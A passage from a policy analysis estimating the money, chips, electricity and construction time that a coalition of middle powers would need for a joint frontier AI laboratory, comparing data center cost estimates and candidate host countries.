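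The EU has found a faster way to borrow for defence. In March 2025 the Commission proposed SAFE, a programme under which the EU borrows up to €150 billion and lends it to member states for weapons. Governments approved it in about ten weeks, using an emergency clause in the EU treaties that requires a qualified majority rather than unanimity. Canada later negotiated its own participation. A coalition could try to copy this for AI, but the European Parliament has challenged the use of the clause in court. SAFE also provides only loans, so if an AI project earned no revenue, countries would have to repay everything they borrowed from their national budgets.

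### Using other people's savings

Australia's pension funds manage more than A$4 trillion, Canada's largest public pension funds manage more than C$2 trillion, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, is worth about $2 trillion. One percent of the combined total would be about $60 billion.

Canada has started to open public funds to AI. According to The Logic (2026), the government may use a new C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund to back "emerging national champions". The Logic's 2025 report on the previous year's budget says that the C$45 billion Canada Infrastructure Bank may now invest in data centers. Neither has to spend a set amount on AI, and both have many other uses for their money.

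Pension funds owe their members a return, so many would be happy to own a data center that earns steady income from a 15-year lease to a government. They would be far less willing to pay for chips that lose value within a few years, and hardly any would fund experiments that usually fail. Pension money could therefore reduce how much governments have to pay at the start, but governments would still owe rent every year and have to pay for most of the research.

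### Promising to buy

Governments can also help without spending money up front. Canada's November budget promises Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of computing through guarantees and purchase agreements (Nichols 2026, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*). Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centers today. The new capacity would hold roughly 275,000 to 450,000 H100 equivalents if it had as many chips per megawatt as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That is several times what the whole core coalition is known to have in public machines and at Mistral's site.

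The promise is meant to help finance data centers. A developer cannot borrow enough to build one until customers have signed long contracts, and lenders trust large foreign companies more than Canadian start-ups as customers. The government seems to want to group start-ups and guarantee payment for the computing they reserve. This would cost taxpayers little or nothing if the start-ups use all of it, but if they fail, the government could have to pay for years of unused computing. The government has not settled the details, and the capacity could be spread across several projects and years.

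Brookings proposes using public purchasing on a much larger scale. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction work a year, so a $50 billion AI budget would equal about 2 percent of their purchases. Because governments have already budgeted for this spending, redirecting it would require no new EU tax or joint borrowing. Early orders of this kind gave Airbus, the European aircraft maker, revenue it could borrow against.

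This would be harder than the €2 trillion figure suggests. Most of that money pays for roads, medicines, hospital equipment and other things that AI cannot replace. Brookings is also referring to AI for factories, power grids and other infrastructure, where a supplier can sell a useful product fairly early. A frontier laboratory would have to spend billions before it had a model to sell. Hospitals and ministries would lose out if they had to buy a worse model than they could get elsewhere. World Trade Organization rules also restrict favouring domestic suppliers, with exceptions for security.

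Purchase guarantees work much better for data centers than for research, because if the joint laboratory failed, a government could let others use the computing it had promised to buy. It could not recover money spent on failed experiments by selling them.

### Whether the obstacle is financial

Brookings calls the obstacles to a European bond "political and legal rather than financial". It estimates that an effort focused on industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but that the most plausible European and national funding instruments can now provide only tens of billions.

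The numbers support this view for the coalition as a whole. If the core borrowed all of Leicht's $500 billion, its debt would rise by about 2 percent of GDP over four years. At a rate of 3.5 percent, interest would be $17.5 billion a year, or 0.07 percent of GDP. EU governments' debts average a little over 80 percent of GDP, so the increase would hardly matter to lenders. Global borrowing costs are rising, however, and the Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) has a section on them.

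Contributing would be much harder for some members than for others. Germany's debt is about 65 percent of GDP, but France's is above 110 percent and Italy's above 130 percent. France's share of a $125 billion annual budget would be around €14 billion. In September 2025 its government lost a confidence vote after proposing €44 billion in savings, and the AI project would require further savings of about a third of that amount every year. France could borrow the money instead, but its deficit is already well above the EU's limit of 3 percent of GDP.

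The wider coalition could share the cost among more countries, though two of the three additional members have large debts. Japan's public debt is more than twice its GDP, mostly owed to its own citizens and institutions, and Britain's is about equal to its GDP. South Korea's is a little over half of its GDP, and the country already has the largest yearly AI budget in the table.

Japan and South Korea would also have to consider how Washington might react. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, from the State Department to countries that have signed a US declaration on AI. Under the draft, they could not combine membership in Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain initiative, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. China's rival organisation was the immediate target, and it is unclear whether the letter was sent. But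 the wording is broad enough to cover a joint laboratory, and Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to Pax Silica.

A coalition could avoid the unanimity rule and the most indebted governments by starting with fewer countries. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Australia have a combined GDP of more than $9 trillion, and none has public debt much above 65 percent of GDP. A budget of $50 billion a year would cost them about 0.5 percent of GDP, less than half what most European NATO members have agreed to add to their defence spending. They would probably want the data centers and jobs in return, and that would make it harder to bring in France, which has Mistral and the largest share of Europe's planned AI data centers.

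## What a given budget would buy

What $50 billion a year would buy depends mostly on the price of AI data centers. In October 2026, the research firm Bernstein estimated that a one-gigawatt data center costs between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, according to 财联社's *海外研选* (2026). A site full of Nvidia's new Rubin chips is at the top of this range, while one with GB200s, from Nvidia's previous Blackwell generation, costs $36.5 billion.

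These prices can change quickly. *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* reported that Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion for Rubin and $40.5 billion for Blackwell in June. Much of the drop since then reflects cheaper memory, which Bernstein now expects to cost $30.60 a gigabyte in a Rubin rack instead of $48. But Bernstein also assumes less storage in each rack and no longer counts storage outside it, so part of the drop comes from a change in what the estimate covers.

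Analysts also mean different things by a gigawatt. Bernstein counts all the power a site draws, of which the computer racks use about 78 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole site. Confusing the two measures can therefore make a cost comparison wrong by almost half. The gigawatts below are for whole sites unless stated otherwise.

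### The price of a gigawatt, a chip and a year

A one-gigawatt Rubin site holds about 3,557 racks at $7.52 million each, or $26.8 billion for the racks. Each rack contains 72 chips, which cost about $55,000 apiece before memory and make up roughly half of the rack's price. Land and buildings ($4.5 billion), power equipment ($3.2 billion), cooling ($1.8 billion) and other mechanical and electrical work add $12.7 billion. The whole site therefore costs about $39.5 billion, or $154,000 per chip.

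| | GB200 (Blackwell) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| One-gigawatt data center | $36.5 billion | $39.5 billion |
| Chips per gigawatt | About 420,000 | About 256,000 |
| Cost per installed chip | $87,000 | $154,000 |
| H100 equivalents per gigawatt | 1.05 million | 1.7 million |
| Cost per H100 equivalent | $35,000 | $23,000 |

The number of GB200s is based on each one using 1,833 watts. The table counts each Rubin chip as 6.7 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, the minimum that IDC's figures for Noetra's machine imply. Bernstein estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin does 2.1 times as much computing as a gigawatt of Blackwell, compared with 1.6 times in the table.

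A coalition would face similar data center costs in most countries. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) compared the economics of AI data centers in ten countries. They found that differences in wages and land prices matter little, because computer equipment makes up most of the cost and sells for about the same price everywhere. They modeled a 100-megawatt site but expect most costs to rise in proportion to size up to a gigawatt.

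British industrial users pay about three times as much for electricity as American ones. But even at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice the American average, Bernstein puts the electricity bill for a one-gigawatt data center at about $1.3 billion a year. The equipment loses far more than that in value every year.

Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 site owned by an American hyperscaler costs $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of server power, or about $7.5 billion per gigawatt of power for the whole site. This includes electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and a return for investors. Every $100 spent on servers adds $24 to the yearly cost, enough to pay for them over about five years. The yearly cost per gigawatt of server power would be about $13 billion if the servers lasted three years and about $7 billion if they lasted seven.

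At $8.5 billion a year, a GB200 costs its owner about $1.78 an hour, or 71 cents per H100 equivalent. Bernstein gets $1.77 with somewhat different assumptions. Renting is much more expensive. In May 2026 the cheapest GB200 that Phillips-Robins and colleagues could find without a long contract cost $10.50 an hour. Even Anthropic, one of the world's largest customers, may be paying nearly $2.90 an hour per H100 equivalent at Colossus. Renting costs more partly because chips are scarce, and also because owners charge for the risk that their chips will stand idle or lose value.

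At $2.90 an hour, renting for 11 to 17 months would cost as much as buying the hardware and paying for its share of the building. Renting would be cheaper for a coalition that wanted a single training run, while buying would be cheaper for one that needed computing for years and had enough work to keep the chips busy.

### The Oxford Martin projection

Abecassis and colleagues project what the world's most expensive training run and computing cluster will cost each year until 2028:

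| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.48 billion | $1.15 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion | 2.4 times |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion | 1.9 times |

The training and cluster costs are simple extrapolations. The training costs start from an estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which includes electricity and a share of the hardware's price but no salaries, and grow at the average rate for the most compute-intensive models from 2016 to 2024. The cluster costs start from the price of the chips, servers and networks behind Grok 3, without the buildings or power supply, and grow at the rate Pilz and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025.

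Abecassis and colleagues point out that these prices cover one run and one cluster, and that a leading laboratory may pay for several of each in a year. The prices exclude the computing needed to serve users. The researchers advise caution and also list forecasts much higher than their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

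Abecassis and colleagues' projection of about $20 billion for a cluster in 2028 was too low from the start. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus already contained $7 billion worth of hardware, according to Pilz and colleagues, more than twice the projection's starting figure. At the same growth rate, $7 billion would become $48 billion by 2028. By March 2026, the largest site had reached about one gigawatt. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, a site that size holds about $20 billion worth of chips, servers and networks, the amount projected for 2028.

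The gap will probably widen. Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to be fully running by September 2027 and to cost more than $100 billion, around two-thirds of it for hardware. The projection for 2027 is $10.8 billion. The computing power of the largest site has more than tripled each year since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Spending grows more slowly because computing gets cheaper, but it probably still grows by a factor of more than 1.9 a year.

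The training costs look more reasonable, and may even be too high. Kaplan gave a limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models released in 2026, and a run of that size would cost $140 million to $520 million. The largest models may have taken between 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation and $2 to $3 per chip-hour, they would have cost $0.4 billion to $2.1 billion, a range with the projected $1.15 billion for 2026 near its middle. Amodei's forecast was apparently too high for Anthropic, his own company. Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic will start a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in January 2027, and even that would cost only $2 billion to $3 billion on the same assumptions.

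Other companies may have spent more than Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic thinks his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he does not know their numbers. The projection is for the most expensive run in the world, which may not be Anthropic's.

The two rows of the projection are also hard to reconcile. The leading run costs 16 percent as much as the leading cluster in 2025, but 32 percent in 2028. If the hardware lasts five years, a run that uses up 32 percent of its value would occupy the whole cluster for 19 months. Nobody would train one model for that long, so by 2028 the leading run must be cheaper than projected or the leading cluster larger. Evidence from 2026 already supports the larger cluster.

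### Leicht's $500 billion

Leicht estimates what it would cost to build, over four years, an organisation that could compete with a leading American laboratory. He calls the result an informed guess and says his numbers for chips and data centres "might be off by a lot". He is fairly confident only of the order of magnitude.

| Item | $ billion | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 | 3 million Blackwell-class chips at sites with 5–6 gigawatts |
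| Political compensation | 80 | Lower electricity bills, payments to host regions and to people who lose out |
| Staff | 65 | About 3,150 people, with compensation for the shares they give up |
| Company buyouts | 25 | About half of the middle powers' AI developers |
| Interim computing | 25 | Rented chips and public supercomputers until the new sites open |
| Energy | 13 | $3 billion for electricity, $10 billion for grids and power plants |
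| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Coding agents for the first 18 months |
| **Total** | **486–511** | |

The items do add up to about $500 billion. More than half of this is for chips and data centers, at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip. That is 6 to 15 percent more than the $87,000 a GB200 costs at Bernstein's prices. Leicht includes a premium because the project would have little experience building data centers and would be buying when chips are scarce. This premium seems modest for a newcomer.

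The premium looks much larger per gigawatt, mainly because Leicht underestimates the power needed. His figures imply $46 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, compared with Bernstein's $36.5 billion. The servers for three million GB200s would use 5.5 gigawatts, and the whole sites would need about seven. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, had about 100,000 GB200s and more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity in December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Thirty such sites would hold about three million GB200s and use more than six gigawatts.

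Leicht's electricity estimate of $3 billion is also too low, and would make more sense as a yearly figure. If the sites filled up evenly over four years, they would use an average of 3.5 gigawatts, and the electricity for the whole period would cost about $18 billion at Bernstein's price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the average American price, and with the chips running at less than full power, it would still cost about $7 billion. Correcting the estimate adds no more than 3 percent to the total.

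For interim computing, $25 billion would rent about a million H100 equivalents for a year at the price Anthropic may be paying for Colossus. Leicht expects this to give researchers more computing for experiments than a major laboratory has, but by late 2026 a million H100 equivalents was at the bottom of the range for one laboratory's research computing. Taking over public supercomputers would add little, since the largest ones in the wider coalition total fewer than 80,000 H100 equivalents.

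#### Staff

Leicht wants about seven founders, who would share $2.5 billion, or about $360 million each. Around 150 senior researchers would receive $10 billion, and 3,000 other technical employees would receive $40 billion. At least another $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares in their old companies that they would forfeit by leaving. This comes to $62.5 billion, which he rounds up to $65 billion.

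The amount Leicht budgets for senior researchers does not match his own assumptions. He would pay them $5 million to $8 million a year, which is $3 billion to $4.8 billion for 150 people over four years. The 3,000 technical employees would each earn about $3.3 million a year. Leicht defends such high pay because American laboratories offer shares that could become very valuable, while a government project would have to pay in cash. Halving the technical employees' pay would save $20 billion, or 4 percent of the total, so even a large error here would not change the result much.

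Spending some of this money on recruits from frontier laboratories would save computing, because the project wouldn't have to repeat failed experiments that they remember. Leicht wants most of the staff to come from these laboratories because they know which methods work, and he calls hiring them a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage. He expects such hiring to become less effective as laboratories divide their research among separate teams and rely more on AI agents, so that fewer people know how everything works.

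#### Agents, buyouts and politics

The $3 billion for foreign AI agents is the smallest item but possibly the hardest to buy. Without them, the project's researchers would work much more slowly than their competitors until they had trained a good coding model of their own. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and other companies could do the same. Leicht hopes that OpenAI might agree to a large contract, or that American laboratories would agree if the project ran the agents on its own chips.

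A coalition could more easily do without the buyouts. Leicht's plan would absorb teams, data and intellectual property from companies such as Mistral and Cohere, but would not build on their existing organisations because none of them has reached the frontier. The cost of the buyouts may partly overlap with the staff budget, since some of these companies' engineers would presumably be among the 3,000 people it covers.

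The $80 billion for political compensation is meant to keep voters and governments from abandoning the project before it produces a frontier model, and would buy no computing or research. Leicht describes it as effectively a package of bribes. He thinks producing the model would take about two years if things went well, and says some governments are already considering such measures for other reasons. Without the compensation and the buyouts, the total would be $381 billion to $406 billion.

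Leicht budgets nothing for replacing worn-out or outdated chips, and keeps no reserve in case a major training run fails. He expects governments to keep subsidising the project after it has built a frontier model, but gives no amount. In a June interview with Reed (2026), he said he expected the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. At that rate, a project launched in December 2026 would cost nearly $600 billion. But hardware prices have fallen. Bernstein's estimate for a Rubin data center dropped by 16 percent between June and October.

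### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Leicht's total is about 24 times the $20.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading cluster of 2028. Around $210 billion of the difference is for items the cluster projection leaves out, such as salaries, buyouts, political compensation and rented computing.

Abecassis and colleagues count only chips, servers and networks in the price of their cluster. Including buildings, power equipment and cooling would raise it to about $30 billion. Leicht's budget of $275 billion to $300 billion would still buy nine or ten such clusters, because he includes all of the project's research computing. That is about the ratio of OpenAI's research computing to its final training runs in 2024.

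The two estimates therefore hardly contradict each other. Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of the equipment for training a leading model, assuming that somebody already knows how, while Leicht estimates the cost of a laboratory that would have to learn how and then keep improving.

A government could wrongly conclude from the $20.6 billion figure that staying at the frontier is cheap, or from the $500 billion figure that it can't afford even one good model.

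### Three budgets

The example below applies the same assumptions to budgets of $20 billion, $100 billion and $500 billion, each spread over four years. Sixty percent goes to data centers, which is the upper end of the share in Leicht's plan. A gigawatt costs $45 billion, the October price for Rubin plus a premium of about 15 percent. The calculation has three steps:

gigawatts = 0.6 × budget ÷ $45 billion

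chips = gigawatts × 256,000

H100 equivalents = chips × 6.7

| | $20 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | $12 billion | $60 billion | $300 billion |
| Everything else | $8 billion | $40 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 0.27 gigawatts | 1.3 gigawatts | 6.7 gigawatts |
| Rubin chips | 68,000 | 340,000 | 1.7 million |
| H100 equivalents | 0.46 million | 2.3 million | 11 million |
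| Target reached, by the standards of late 2026 | One final training run | One laboratory's research computing | One laboratory's whole fleet |
| New chips and electricity, per year | $2 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion |

At June's prices, each budget would buy about 17 percent less computing power. The sites would also take years to build, and the targets will have grown by then.

**$20 billion** would pay for a final training run as large as any that laboratories are likely to have used in 2026. The site could complete 10^27 FLOP in about two months at 40 percent utilisation, or in about five months if half of the work were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation. But it would have only 13 to 46 percent of one leading laboratory's research computing.

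Staff would be a bigger problem. At Leicht's average pay for technical employees, 300 people would cost $4 billion over four years, half of the money left after paying for the data center. Leicht's project would employ ten times as many. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula for software progress, a team with a tenth of a leading lab's research labor and a fifth of its research computing would improve its methods about a seventh as fast. It might train one good model with what its recruits already knew and then fall behind.

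A coalition that wanted only one model would do better to rent chips than to buy them. At $2.90 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $0.2 billion to $0.5 billion, and one of 10^27 FLOP costs $2 billion to $5 billion. The coalition could pay for a second attempt at the larger run and several hundred staff and still spend less than $20 billion. However, it would own no chips afterward, and the chips' owner could withdraw access before the work was finished.

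A project with **$100 billion** could spend $60 billion on 2.3 million H100 equivalents, which would put it in the middle of the range for one laboratory's research computing in late 2026. The remaining $40 billion could pay 1,500 technical employees for four years ($20 billion) and rent about 400,000 H100 equivalents for a year while the first site was being built ($10 billion). That would leave $10 billion for electricity, foreign AI agents and compensation for lost shares. There would be no money for buyouts or for political compensation on the scale that Leicht suggests.

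Anthropic's accounts lead to a similar estimate. This project's $60 billion data center budget would pay for about three years of the company's research computing at the mid-2026 rate, with most of the money going to rent. If the coalition bought the chips instead, it would get more computing for the same money, but most of it would come later.

**$500 billion** would buy 11 million H100 equivalents, more than the 7 million that OpenAI might have for research and customers together at the end of 2026. If the coalition let commercial cloud companies serve most customers, it could use nearly all of its chips for research, giving it at least three times as much research computing as any laboratory will probably have in late 2026.

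Leicht's three million Blackwell chips provide only as much computing as 7.5 million H100s. The same budget buys more computing in the example because Rubin chips do more per dollar. A coalition would probably have to buy Rubin or something newer anyway, since Bernstein expects shipments of the B200, a widely used Blackwell chip, to almost stop in 2027.

#### Replacing the chips

All three projects would have to keep buying chips. Amazon writes off its servers over five years and Meta over four to five, according to 财联社. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace their chips every four years. Chips that old usually still work, but newer ones use power more efficiently, and a GB200 site that switched to Rubin would get at least 60 percent more computing from the same electricity.

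Buildings, power equipment and most of the cooling last much longer than servers, so they would not need replacing at the same time, and a new set of servers costs about two-thirds as much as the original data center. Replacing a fifth of the servers each year would cost $1.6 billion for the smallest project, $8 billion for the middle one and $41 billion for the largest. The yearly totals in the table include these sums and electricity, but not salaries. A project that opened its first site in the second year would have five-year-old chips by the seventh, so the first replacements would be due soon after the four-year budget ran out.

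The core coalition's governments have committed about $3 billion to $5 billion a year to AI, enough to maintain the smallest project and pay a few hundred researchers. Maintaining the largest would take at least ten times what they have committed.

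## Electricity, chips and construction time

A coalition that had raised the money would still need somewhere with enough electricity to run the chips. The table shows how much power each target would take, using the earlier figures of 1.05 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt for GB200s and 1.7 million for Rubin chips.

| Target, by the standards of late 2026 | H100 equivalents | Site power with GB200s | Site power with Rubin chips |
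|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 32,000 | 30 megawatts | 19 megawatts |
| One run of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days | 320,000 | 300 megawatts | 190 megawatts |
| One laboratory's research computing | 1–3.5 million | 1–3.3 gigawatts | 0.6–2.1 gigawatts |
| One laboratory's whole fleet | 2–7 million | 1.9–6.7 gigawatts | 1.2–4.1 gigawatts |

Even on real H100s, which use more electricity for the same work, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need only about 50 megawatts including cooling. Leicht estimates that his project would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, at least a hundred times as much. The figure is more likely about seven gigawatts, or 4.4 if the project used Rubin chips.

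As of 2025, the power required to train a frontier model was doubling every year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, even though chips were becoming about 40 percent more energy-efficient annually. A site just big enough to train a 2026 frontier model would soon be too small to train newer ones.

Six gigawatts used around the clock come to about 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 2 percent of the EU's electricity generation. The national comparisons in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* imply that this is about 5 percent of generation in Japan, 10 percent in France and 18 percent in the UK. France could cover it from its net electricity exports, which were 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 10 gigawatts.

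### The wait for a grid connection

A national electricity surplus is of little use to a data center unless nearby lines and substations can carry the power. Before connecting a large customer, a grid operator has to check that the local network can handle the load at the busiest hour of the year, and it often has to build new lines. Large transformers, which raise or lower the voltage, are in short supply. In North America the average wait for one is more than two years, up from one year before the pandemic, and some buyers wait five, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

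France has surplus electricity, but connecting to the grid can be slow. Data centers in the most crowded parts of the Paris region wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than permits and construction take, according to Loupia (2026) on the French technology site Clubic. Planned data centers had reserved 5 gigawatts of French capacity at the end of 2024 and nearly 21 gigawatts by October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). The later figure is about a third of the country's average generation. The Shift Project, a French think tank, warns that these reservations compete with factories that want to switch from fossil fuels to electricity (LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026)).

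Developers won't build all of these projects. They often apply for power in several places and use it in one, and some applicants have neither money nor customers. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers withdraw two-thirds of data center requests when they have to pay to stay in the queue. According to AtmoGreen Studio's *Raccordement au réseau*, the French grid operator RTE plans to stop serving applicants in order of arrival in early 2027 and give priority to projects that are ready. A joint laboratory with government money and a site would benefit from that rule.

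A coalition could also offer to switch off its data centers when the grid is under strain. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if these could cut their demand 1 percent of the time. Cloud companies find that hard because their customers expect uninterrupted service. A training run can stop for a few hours and resume from saved progress, so a laboratory without customers would have an advantage in negotiating with grid operators.

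### What a year of delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared ten countries using a financial model of a 100-megawatt site full of GB200s, owned by a hyperscaler. The countries were the United States, Canada, the UK, France, Germany, Finland, India, South Korea, Australia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). For each, they estimated construction and running costs, taxes, the time until the first chips run, income over the following 12 years, and the value of the business at the end. They assumed that a GB200 initially earns $10 an hour and that customers use 70 percent of the available hours. Each country's result is the average of two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which gas turbines on the site supply power until the connection is ready.

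A US site was worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening it a year late reduced its value by $543 million, or about 5.5 percent.

| Change to the US site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, partly passed on to the buyer | $172 million |

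The estimated cost of delay follows almost entirely from the model's discount rate, which is about 6 percent a year after inflation. At that rate, delaying $10 billion of value by a year costs about $570 million, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the details of the site. The $543 million does not appear to include what a coalition would fear most, losing the advantages of getting chips early. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a developer with earlier access can build better models, win customers and use those models in its research.

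The UAE ranked first, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States. Finland and Canada came next, followed by India, and Germany came last. The order closely follows how fast each country can build. The UAE takes about 22 months from project approval to first operation, the United States 24, the UK 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth. The baseline does not account for the war in Iran, and a long war could push the UAE down to sixth.

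The American estimate is the most reliable, since it draws on 20 projects that Epoch AI tracks. Sites with their own power took 13 months on average and grid-powered sites took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and the sample probably favours fast builders. For India's grid, they relied mainly on two projects by one company. They have moderate-to-low confidence in their figures for countries outside the United States, and none of the figures includes the time needed to find a site or get early permits.

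### Where a coalition could build

The table combines their estimates with the connection times they collected from the International Energy Agency and local reports, and with Loupia's figure for Paris.

| Host | Approval to first operation | Reported wait for the grid | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | About 2–3 years | Up to 9 years near Paris | Nuclear surplus and some prepared sites |
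| Finland | About 2–3 years | No figure | Cheap wind power, cool climate, some weak transmission lines |
| Spain | Not in the model | 3–5 years | Strong sun for solar power |
| Canada | About 2–3 years | No figure | Cheap power and cool climate |
| Australia | About 2–3 years | More than 2 years in Queensland | Strong sun, but no large AI site known by mid-2026 |
| Japan | Not in the model | More than 5 years around Tokyo | Little spare grid capacity near the capital |
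| South Korea | 40 months | No figure | More than half of recent grid upgrades ran late |
| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years, up to 7 in Northern Virginia | For comparison |

Electricity prices differ a good deal between countries but should not decide where to build. Wholesale power in 2024 averaged about €46 a megawatt-hour in Finland, €58 in France and €63 in Spain. Choosing Spain over Finland would add about €150 million a year to the electricity bill of a one-gigawatt site that costs $39.5 billion to build. Large industrial users in South Korea pay around 13 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with the 7.5 cents that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for the United States, and Japanese prices are similar to South Korea's. By comparison, opening a one-gigawatt site a year late costs over $5 billion if the cost of delay grows in proportion to size.

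France looks like the best place in the core coalition for a large site, as long as the site is not near Paris. The government has identified 12 sites where it has already dealt with land permits, and four near power stations that it says allow "almost immediate grid connection". The state-owned utility EDF is creating a unit to turn its old fossil-fuel power stations into data center sites, according to La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026). Europe 2031 describes similar potential in Germany and Poland, where some closed industrial plants still have grid connections of about a gigawatt. Using one of these connections could spare a German site much of the usual wait.

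Finland, like the other Nordic countries, suits a smaller site that has to open soon. Its authorities process different permits in parallel, and wind farms have given it spare power. Canada has similar advantages and more room, and private developers have announced gigawatt-scale projects there that would be large enough if they go ahead. Australia's government promises quicker approval to data centers that pay for renewable energy and share the benefits with local people. Japan and South Korea would contribute more through their chip industries than through their grids. South Korea has announced sites of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt, but one of its main transmission lines to the Seoul region is eight years late.

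In November 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to limit how long authorities may take to process permits for grids, renewable energy and storage (AtmoGreen Studio's *Réseaux électriques*). The agreement still needs formal adoption, and a power line takes years to build once permitted. The limits will probably do little for a first cluster but could help with its expansion.

Only the final training run needs a single large site, and about 200 megawatts of Rubin chips would be enough for the largest runs of 2026. The rest of the computing could be done wherever power is available, which would also make it easier to give several countries a share.

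### How fast American companies build

Epoch AI dates the construction of American data centers from satellite pictures, permits and company statements. Two of the largest are Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses and which runs on the grid, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which runs on gas turbines. The table combines Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026). The megawatts cover only the computing equipment, not cooling.

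| | New Carlisle | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing begins | February 2024 | February 2025 |
| First chips running | June 2025: 398 megawatts after 16 months | October 2025: 239 megawatts after 8 months |
| More than 900 megawatts | March 2026: 910 megawatts after 25 months | June 2026: 946 megawatts after 16 months |

The New Carlisle data center had more than a gigawatt of computing equipment by October 2026 and was still the world's largest in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI projects that Microsoft will have more than two gigawatts at one site in Wisconsin by 2028.

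These times slightly understate how long the projects took. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, by which time the developer has usually found a site and arranged for power. SpaceX also started Colossus 2 next to an existing building. The power estimates are rough, and about one in five is wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

In Portugal, construction of the Sines data campus began beside a former coal power station in April 2022, and the first building opened in late 2024, according to Construction Digital's *Start Campus*. The campus could use the old plant's seawater intake for cooling, and the government had declared it a project of national interest. Yet by July 2026 it had only 33 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) projects 233 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027, more than five years after work began,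 and the developer plans to reach 1.2 gigawatts by 2030.

Part of the difference comes from demand. Amazon knew that Anthropic would use every chip, while a developer without a customer has no reason to hurry. A coalition would be its own customer, so it would have reason to build quickly. The expanded Sines site would also be large enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about two months, but Microsoft has already reserved it.

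A British project in Northumberland is slower still. Planning documents for the 720-megawatt site give 2030 for the first operation and 2036 for completion.

American projects also face local resistance. Lordstown, Ohio, banned future data centers after OpenAI chose it for a Stargate site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A coalition that picked its host for speed would need the consent of local residents, which is partly why Leicht wants to pay host regions.

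### Gas turbines as a shortcut

Generating power on site can save a year or more. At Colossus 2, it seems to have saved about nine months in reaching 900 megawatts, if New Carlisle is a fair comparison. SpaceX put its turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

Generating equipment is scarce because so many buyers want it at once. Buyers of large turbines wait two to three years or longer, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, says it has sold everything it can make through 2028. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports some waits of as long as seven years for the most efficient type, which also captures waste heat to make more electricity. Developers have turned instead to modified jet engines, ship engines and turbines on lorries. Fuel cells arrive within three to four months but are much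 more expensive.

Crusoe, OpenAI's partner at Abilene, Texas, had the first two buildings running 12 months after it began putting them up, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured. But faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter, and later buildings fell behind schedule. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt excluding chips, compared with the usual $9 billion to $11 billion for a data center on the grid. The turbines probably explain only part of that gap, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model implies that turbines cost roughly $2 billion per gigawatt.

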